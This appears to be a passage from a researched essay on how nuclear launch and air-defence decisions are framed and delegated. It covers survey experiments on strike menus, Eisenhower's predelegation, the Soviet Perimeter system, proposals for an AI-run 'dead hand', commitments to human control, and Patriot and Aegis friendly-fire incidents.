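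*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, describes how many people refrain from retaliating when the menu lists that option, while most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't. The article doesn't give the size of the effect, so a rule author can't use it to estimate how many bad decisions adding the option would prevent.

### Adding a second strike

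The largest of these experiments instead tested whether people who already have a non-nuclear option become more willing to use nuclear weapons when they see two possible nuclear strikes rather than one. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults online about an imaginary war with Iran that Iran had started and the United States expected to win. Participants could continue the ground war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. For half of them the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and for the other half 2 million. In a version of the scenario reproduced in the paper's supplement, the military's report to the president recommends no particular course, unlike the advice in the simulation.

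The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of seven conditions with different American losses. In five, the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 soldiers and the strike would prevent all of these deaths. In the sixth, the strike would reduce the deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and in the seventh, the article mentioned no losses. Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the article mentioned no losses to 50% when the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. When the losses were low, people were about as willing to support a strike that would kill 2 million civilians as one that would kill 100,000.

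Later in the survey, everyone learned that the military had revised its plan and could now strike either of two places in the city. One strike would kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Participants chose again, and the ground war was still an option.

| Strike shown at first | Chose it at first | Chose either strike once both were listed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% (28.2% smaller, 4.0% larger) | +0.6 points |
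| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% (34.9% smaller, 5.1% larger) | +12.4 points |

Listing the smaller strike beside the larger one therefore raised support for using a nuclear weapon by 12.4 percentage points. In this group, 169 people who had at first preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, and 259 switched to it from the larger one. One participant, who hated thinking this way, found the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

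The published figures do not fit the decoy effect well, although some accounts of this research, including the one in Scientific American, use it to explain the result. The decoy effect occurs when adding an unattractive option makes another look better. People who began with the smaller strike did see a much worse one added, but their support for nuclear use barely changed. Some moved to the larger strike and others went back to the ground war, which roughly cancelled out the new support. Support changed much more when the researchers added a *less* destructive option. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues attribute this to comparison: 100,000 deaths seem more acceptable to someone who has just been considering 2 million.

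Both groups ended up with the same three options, but 40.0% of one group chose a strike, compared with 32.2% of the other. Each group had well over a thousand people, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The main difference between the groups was which strike they had seen first. A president's decision may therefore depend on whether the briefing officer starts with the largest option or a smaller one, even if the full menu is the same.

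A limited option can make nuclear use more likely but the first strike less deadly, so these results don't show that planners should remove small strikes. Multiplying the share of people who chose each strike by its death toll gives the average number of civilian deaths per decision. In the group that began with the larger strike, adding the smaller one cut this average from 552,000 to about 137,000, because most supporters of the larger strike abandoned it. In the other group, adding the larger strike raised the average from 31,600 to about 108,000, although total support for a strike hardly changed. Which effect matters more depends on how likely any nuclear strike is to lead to further ones, which the survey did not ask about.

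Nobody in the survey faced a deadline or an incoming attack. In its scenario, the United States would have been the first to use a nuclear weapon, in a war it was already winning. The results are therefore evidence about how menus affect the choice, but they can't show how time pressure would change it. The participants were also paid online volunteers, whereas a president has advisers and would have to live with the consequences. Still, some differences between participants were large enough that they could matter in a system that relies on one person. The researchers treated agreement with eight statements, such as support for the death penalty, as signs of a punitive outlook. Participants who agreed with at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who agreed with one or none.

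### Giving restraint its own page

Weiner proposes requiring advisers to present a president with an option not to launch alongside any nuclear options, and to give it equal visual and audio support. She sees no harm in this requirement. Slovic and colleagues would put "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strikes, along with non-nuclear responses and ways to signal a wish to calm the crisis.

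The proposal would cost almost nothing, remove no weapons and leave the president's authority unchanged. It also follows from the official position that the president may always decline to launch, so the government can hardly object to a briefing that mentions this. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the prompt option, but they also write that the conference call should not pressure the president into a decision. An enemy would learn nothing new from the extra page, because everyone already knows that a president can decline to launch.

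A page on restraint could still achieve less than its supporters hope. Participants in the Iran survey always saw the ground war listed in the same format as the strikes and had no time limit, yet between a quarter and two fifths of them chose a nuclear weapon. The wording would matter too. A page consisting only of the sentence "all land-based missiles will be lost" would be an argument for launching. To be as informative as the pages on strikes, it would have to cover which forces would survive, how the president would reach them and which responses would still be possible the next day.

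"Pause and verify" needs even more care, because a pause uses up the time available. With five minutes left, a president would need to know what the officers could still check, how long it would take and whether there would be time to launch afterwards. If the next radar report were due in two minutes, waiting for it would be a usable option. If no new evidence could arrive before the deadline, pausing would be the same as deciding not to launch before impact, and planners should state this on the page. A longer menu also takes longer to read, so planners might have to remove a strike option to make room.

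The page would be more persuasive if waiting were in fact safer. Chambers and colleagues suggest several measures that would help, though their aim is to reduce time pressure in general. They want forces and communications that are more likely to survive an attack, which would make waiting less risky. They also suggest more non-nuclear strike options, earlier warning of an enemy's preparations, and training for the advisers who would join the call. They considered abolishing prompt launch, which would remove the deadline, but rejected the idea because the president would then lack the option in an extreme case and adversaries would know that.

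In slower crises, time pressure is no reason to leave the decision to one person. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues recommend that the president not hold the authority alone and that the procedure guarantee time for consultation and dissent. Daniel Post, one of the researchers and a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, argues in NTI's *Risky Business* that sole authority has little benefit when time is not pressing. The imaginary war with Iran is such a case, since a president considering the first use of a nuclear weapon could take a day to hear objections. During an incoming attack, there might be no time to bring in a second decision-maker, and the options presented to the president would matter more.

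Researchers could test the extra page by randomly assigning participants in the simulation to a menu with or without the option to refrain. The participants should include officials who would join a real conference call, and some of the simulated attacks should be false alarms. The results would show how often the page prevents a mistaken launch and how often it changes the response to a real attack.

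## Nuclear retaliation authorised before an attack

A menu of strike options is useless if the attack kills the president or cuts the president off from the armed forces. An enemy who expected this might hope to escape retaliation by striking the leaders and their communications first. A state can weaken that hope by deciding on its retaliation beforehand, so that the response does not depend on any particular leader surviving.

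Authorising retaliation in advance could also guard against a survivor who sees no point in retaliating once deterrence has failed. Whoever writes the rules has a reason to leave that person no choice if they want enemies to believe the threat. The United States and the Soviet Union both planned for the loss of their leaders, but the evidence suggests that both still left the final decision to a person.

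### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend US territory against air attack, and he soon came to support broader ones. Giving commanders this authority in advance is known as *predelegation*. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the instructions, which the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, spent years getting declassified.

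Eisenhower's authorisation dates from 22 May 1957, and officials were still revising the detailed instructions three years later. The commanders who received the authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

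A commander could act without the president's approval only in a major attack. This could be a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine firing missiles at it, an attack on a major US force, or a major assault on an area abroad where such forces were stationed. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or the president's stand-in. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, officers could act only if they had authenticated a nuclear attack by procedures the president had approved and could not reach the Joint Chiefs. A February 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets. They had to report any use to the president immediately.

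A nuclear response still required human consent, but a commander could give it in the president's place. The declassified passages permit a nuclear response in certain circumstances but do not order one. The commander had to judge whether the attack was real, whether it was large enough and whether the president was out of reach.

These judgements could go badly wrong. The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had overrun US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Losing contact was also poor evidence of an attack, because communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed for part of the day. The Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, reportedly passed his authority to officers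 below him, whose links to Hawaii were also unreliable. Eisenhower had said in 1958 that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out".

Eisenhower had tried to prevent this sort of drift. He repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood it the same way. He also kept some chance of stopping a retaliation that had already begun. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A president who regained contact during the hours of flight could therefore have called off the bombers, though not ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

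The public did not learn about the instructions until the early 1980s. The instructions made retaliation more certain, but they could not help deter a Soviet attack unless Soviet leaders guessed that they existed. The documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that some elements of it still existed when the government released the documents.

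### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had less warning time than the United States because it had no radars near the American launch sites. Its planners therefore relied mainly on retaliating after the first warheads had landed, which required a way to pass on the order even if Moscow had been destroyed. One such system was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it.

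*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains how the system fitted into the wider launch procedure. In peacetime, the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. If an alarm seemed valid, an officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. The leaders could then issue a "preliminary command", which allowed launch orders to pass through the network but did not launch anything. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still choose not to respond.

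The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to give the launch order itself. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. Special command rockets would then transmit the order to individual missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

General Varfolomei Korobushin said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure (the pressure wave from an explosion) would have triggered the system, according to Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a radio hobbyists' wiki page and a weak source, says the system would then shut down if the links to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack. If the links had failed, it would transfer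 launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Accounts disagree about how much the people in the bunker decided. The journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* describes Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had activated it. According to the wiki, the machine determines only the moment at which the crew receives its authority. Podvig writes that the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown, but that Soviet documents contain evidence about full automation. In the 1980s, officials discussed a mode that would launch without human involvement, which they would switch on in a period of threat after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. These documents seem to be the best evidence available because they address the disputed point, although Podvig warns that Soviet records in general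 are fragmentary.

If Podvig is right, Perimeter required its crew's consent, but the crew probably wouldn't have had a real choice. A single bomb on Moscow could have caused both the explosion and the silence from headquarters. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for one detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. A crew in a bunker with dead telephone lines would have had trouble finding out who had set off the bomb or whether more were coming.

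Perimeter may nevertheless have made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who were unsure about a warning could issue the preliminary command and wait, knowing that somebody could retaliate if they died. But leaders would presumably issue that command more readily than a launch order, so a false alarm could activate the system during a crisis, leaving only the sensors and the crew to prevent a mistaken launch.

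### Stanislav Petrov's report

The best-known test of Soviet warning officers came on the night of 26 September 1983, before Perimeter was in service. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the early-warning satellites when a computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. The system automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command.

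Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, which would normally have been a reason to confirm the warning. But the crew could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which showed no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and his superiors needed his assessment well before then, so he probably had only minutes to decide.

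Some of his reasons came from outside the system. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even at a tense time, and expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, produced false alarms. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

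Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov is often credited with preventing one. Petrov could neither launch a missile nor stop the alarm from reaching his superiors. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that officers there were preparing to act on this one. At that stage, they could have obtained only the preliminary command. Petrov's judgement helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, but they would probably have reached it anyway.

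Other officers also departed from the expected response in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one division's command centre obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake. Their rejection of a false order corresponds to a high r in the earlier calculation, but the same scepticism might also have delayed a real order (a high s). Podvig attributes much of this scepticism to experience with unreliable equipment. Officers with a better warning system might be less likely to doubt it, and a false alarm in the middle of a war would be harder to dismiss as implausible.

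### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose letting a machine decide more than Perimeter did. They argue that new weapons are further reducing the president's time to respond, which was hours when the threat came from bombers. They quote an engineer at RAND, an American research institute, who estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach command posts undetected and destroy them.

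Under their proposal, the president would set a standing rule in advance for which response should follow which kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select one of the approved options and direct the forces to carry it out. They point out that this goes well beyond a dead man's switch, because the machine would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station weapons close to its adversaries, leaving them equally short of time, and hope that this would push them into arms control. They see serious drawbacks in all three and admit that AI has many failures of its own. For example,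 an AI can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it cannot practise nuclear war that way. They say they mainly want the government to address the loss of time, whichever solution it adopts.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the threat is much less new than they suggest. Over a long flight, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives the president more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have threatened Washington for decades. The machine would also have to work with bad information, since an adversary would feed it false data before a war and destroy its sensors once fighting began. Go, though complex, doesn't pose this problem because the whole board is visible. O'Brien also objects that nobody can hold a computer accountable for millions of deaths. He would use AI to help analysts piece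 together warning signs, but leave the decision to people.

The time argument holds only if the United States has to respond before impact. Six minutes of warning would leave no time for the president's consent, but submarines could still retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on submarines means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. An automatic counterattack could save those people only by deterring the attack. Launching it before impact would also give up Perimeter's main safeguard, which was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

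O'Brien suggests cheaper ways of keeping control, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort. These letters are sealed instructions that a submarine captain opens if the government appears to have been destroyed. The captain could spend days checking whether the country still existed. The letters are also pre-authorised responses, so this part of O'Brien's objection is more about the machine and the haste than about deciding beforehand.

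### Commitments to human control

In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first such statement by the two countries. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, then made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

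Later commitments are broader and vaguer. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that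 neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Two US bills from June 2026 on human responsibility in defence systems had not passed by late November, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

Suppose a president signed a rule under which a machine would launch a particular strike once it had detected ten nuclear explosions on US soil and lost contact with every possible successor. The 2024 statement might not rule this out, since the president could argue that a person made "the decision" by signing the rule. A critic could answer that someone must also decide whether the conditions have been met, and that a machine would be doing so. The published wording does not settle the disagreement. The critic's case would be stronger against Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, in which the machine also chooses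 the response.

The American law is stricter in one respect, because it requires human action in *execution*. A machine that fired the missiles itself would conflict with it, even if a person had written the rule it followed. A machine that sent a valid order to launch crews might comply, because the crews would still turn the keys, even though they would check only that the order was genuine. The provision applies only to AI, so a simple circuit connecting blast sensors to a transmitter might fall outside it.

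Bessent also said that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved", which suggests that a person would take part at the moment of launch. But "involved" could also cover whoever switched the system on, or those who set its limits beforehand, which Baum and Laux call the anticipatory role. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has asked the US and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because they could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

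To exclude a standing rule, a commitment would have to specify when the person decides. It could require that, once an attack has begun, an authorised person decides whether to launch, based on evidence about that attack and with the freedom to refuse. Eisenhower's predelegation would meet this requirement, as would Perimeter if its crew could refuse to launch, but the automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed would not. Outsiders would find it very hard to verify compliance, since the only difference between the two versions of Perimeter might be whether a launch requires the crew's decision.

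## Patriot batteries and Aegis warships firing on preset rules

The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can be switched between two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because of the inquiries that followed, outsiders know far more about what the Patriot operators could see and do than about the crew in Perimeter's bunker.

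### Classification and firing modes

Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its software compares their flight profiles with stored criteria. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The software uses these results to classify each object, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew sees a symbol for that class on screen.

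An operator who accepts the class shown by the symbol has little left to decide about firing. Commanders have already written rules of engagement that set out what the crew may do about each class, and the firing mode determines whether the crew has to act at all.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system, much of it as an Army psychologist. He considers the semi-automatic mode a modest step beyond the older Hawk missile system, with more help from the computer but an operator still in the loop. The automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, and operators have few chances to influence an engagement. They can abort a missile in flight, but only if they recognise the mistake before the missile hits.

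### The Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and launched in self-defence.

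The symbol was wrong because the criteria for assigning it were very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base happened to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could not query the aircraft in the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. If the Tornado's equipment had lost all power, it might not have answered that query either.

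The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it fired automatically.

An operator in this position could approve the launch or wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known this, and if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them. They could perhaps have radioed the neighbouring battery, but a minute is not long to pass a question to headquarters and get an answer. Switching off the radar would in principle have left an anti-radiation missile without a target, but it would also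 have blinded a battery that was protecting ground troops from missile attack.

The crew therefore had the authority to hold fire but no independent information to justify doing so, because everything they knew about the aircraft came from the battery's own radar, software and IFF. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

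Accounts of the shooting differ on how much time the crew had. The Ministry puts it at one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's attention to human performance, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The shorter figure may cover only the last step of the decision, but neither source explains how it arrived at its figure.

The other is the firing mode, which the Ministry does not name. It writes that the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. However, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". Both could be true if batteries used automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, since the software had classified the Tornado as something other than a ballistic missile. Either way, the Ministry's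 account implies that the crew had time to stop the launch, and they saw no reason to.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot battery locked its radar on to a US Air Force F-16, SpaceNews reported in 2005. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft, mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The attack destroyed the battery, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of accidents with air defence systems. The published accounts do not give the battery's firing mode or how long the pilot had to respond. Much like the crew that had shot down the Tornado, the pilot had an alarming signal, no sign that its source was friendly and a strong reason not to wait.

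By then commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, firing now required approval, in the form of an order to ready the launchers, where before it had required only that nobody veto it.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead,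 and the pilot died.

Hawley's earlier report says instead that the software misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The later version is more detailed and explains how the missile could have homed in on an aircraft that nobody had aimed at. No published account gives the number of seconds the director had.

The director meant to approve only readiness, but the approval led to a launch. In Olson and Sarter's study, airline pilots were worst at catching this kind of failure, in which an approval does more than the person expects. Commanders had improvised the arrangement only days earlier, using a control meant for another purpose. An order that could only mean "fire" would have been a better safeguard.

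Someone could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight. He doubted that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, and they could hardly have known to abort while they believed they were shooting at a missile.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. After that, a battery needed specific authorisation for each engagement, and Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical. He thinks the decision took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it is unknown how the restriction would have affected missile defence.

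### Crews trained to trust the system

Hawley was not surprised by the shootings. Patriot's designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few friendly objects at that height, and a mistaken launch mattered little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot worked lower down, among aircraft, where its software was much more likely to encounter something ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

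In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles came in too fast for Patriot operators to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army believed that Patriot had done very well, but Hawley reports anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning against reliance on automatic mode, but the Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training.

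Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the crews' training and procedures did not include this information. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question". The British inquiry described the training similarly and found that it had neglected false alarms. An Army board criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and judged the crews' standard too low for such a lethal system.

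Patriot crews learned automation bias in training. Their instructors told them the machine was right, and nothing happened during their long shifts to contradict this. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. The Board also found three shortcomings behind the incidents with friendly aircraft:

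- The encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air defence systems did not share what they knew, so that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software were a poor match for the war. They were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas this war had few missiles and a sky full of friendly aircraft.

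The Board called for more operator involvement and control. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much time. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, replied that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed, which may be right but is a weak defence if the system was designed for a different war.

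A better argument for automation is that operators who approved each shot could fall behind during an attack by many ballistic missiles at once and let some through. Hawley accepts this, but warns that crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war. He hoped the accidents would not lead the Pentagon to slow down future operations.

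### Friendly aircraft among the missile alarms

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot had nine ballistic missiles to stop. If the software had misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, a hypothetical rate, and recognised all nine real missiles, it would have raised about 13 missile alarms. About four of them, or 31%, would have been for friendly aircraft. The actual record was not much better, as two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, brought down friendly aircraft.

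An error rate of one in 10,000 would be hard to discover before a war, because a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 90% chance of producing no errors. The Board also notes that about 60 batteries were deployed, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. In that case, even one error in a million observations would have produced several false alarms.

Having a person check every alarm would not necessarily have been better. In the illustration, firing at all 13 would still do more good than harm if letting a missile through were more than about half as bad as shooting down an aircraft. If letting a missile hit a crowded base were ten times as bad as shooting down an aircraft, a crew that spared all four aircraft but missed one of the nine missiles would do more harm than good. A human check is worthwhile here only if it misses very few real missiles, which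 is why the automatic mode appealed to the Army.

The calculation differs by missile type. All nine real missiles were ballistic, and US crews engaged no real anti-radiation missile. If all four misread aircraft had appeared as anti-radiation missiles, as the Tornado did, every alarm of that type would have been false, and ignoring them would have let no real missile through. Planners could not have known this in advance, but they knew something about Iraq's weapons. They could have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles without slowing the response to ballistic ones, and the Tornado crew's safety would not have depended on how two soldiers interpreted a symbol.

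### Aegis doctrine statements

The captain has more influence over such criteria on warships that use Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. The crew can enter if-then rules called *doctrine statements*, which the captain approves and orders switched on or off. An invented example is "if an unidentified object is within 20 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet, faster than 500 knots and heading for the ship, then engage it."

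A preset rule can launch a weapon, but it can also just assign an object an identity or prepare an engagement that an operator still has to approve. A captain can therefore let a rule fire automatically on fast, low missiles, while someone watches who may be able to stop it, and require consent for everything else.

The time budget explains why a captain might want both. Suppose that a missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away. The ship wants to hit it no closer than 10 kilometres, a point it reaches after 50 seconds. If detection takes 10 seconds and the ship's own missile needs 11 to get there, 29 seconds remain for the briefing and the decision. A high-flying airliner that the radar picks up 90 kilometres away at 200 metres per second would take seven and a half minutes to reach the ship. (These figures are invented too.)

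The captain writes the rules and is also the senior operator, which removes one weakness of the Patriot arrangement. A captain who knows that friendly jets will return low and fast from a particular direction can exclude that direction or switch the statement off. This also meets Baum and Laux's requirement that somebody be able to revise the limits. But the conditions are only as reliable as the data they use. If IFF has failed, a statement about unidentified objects may cover friendly forces.

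### The Vincennes

The best-known Aegis disaster resulted from a human decision to fire, not an automatic launch. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

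The Navy's investigators recovered the ship's data recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and one had associated it with a military code. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. The investigators attributed the false reports to stress and the expectation of an attack, which distorted how the crew read their data.

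The data may have been harder to read than this suggests. Operators had to compare successive altitude figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts also pointed out that the airliner's track number changed during the incident, and that its old number passed to an American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number could have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

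The Vincennes crew would not have launched if they had used the information from Aegis properly. More trust in the data might have saved the airliner, whereas the Tornado's crew died partly because soldiers trusted a symbol on their display. Hawley found that the Army's documents on human performance in Patriot did not mention the Vincennes, although specialists had widely discussed the incident.

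### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired at two American jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit an F/A-18 Super Hornet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck's account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

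The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been launching drones and anti-ship missiles at the Navy's ships. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they mistook the two jets for anti-ship missiles. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening and had performed badly for weeks. The IFF equipment had also failed repeatedly. The ship's display therefore labelled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators found that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

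TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds several other ways the crew lost information. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble. The crew on duty did not know that IFF was not working, because reports of the failures had not reached them.

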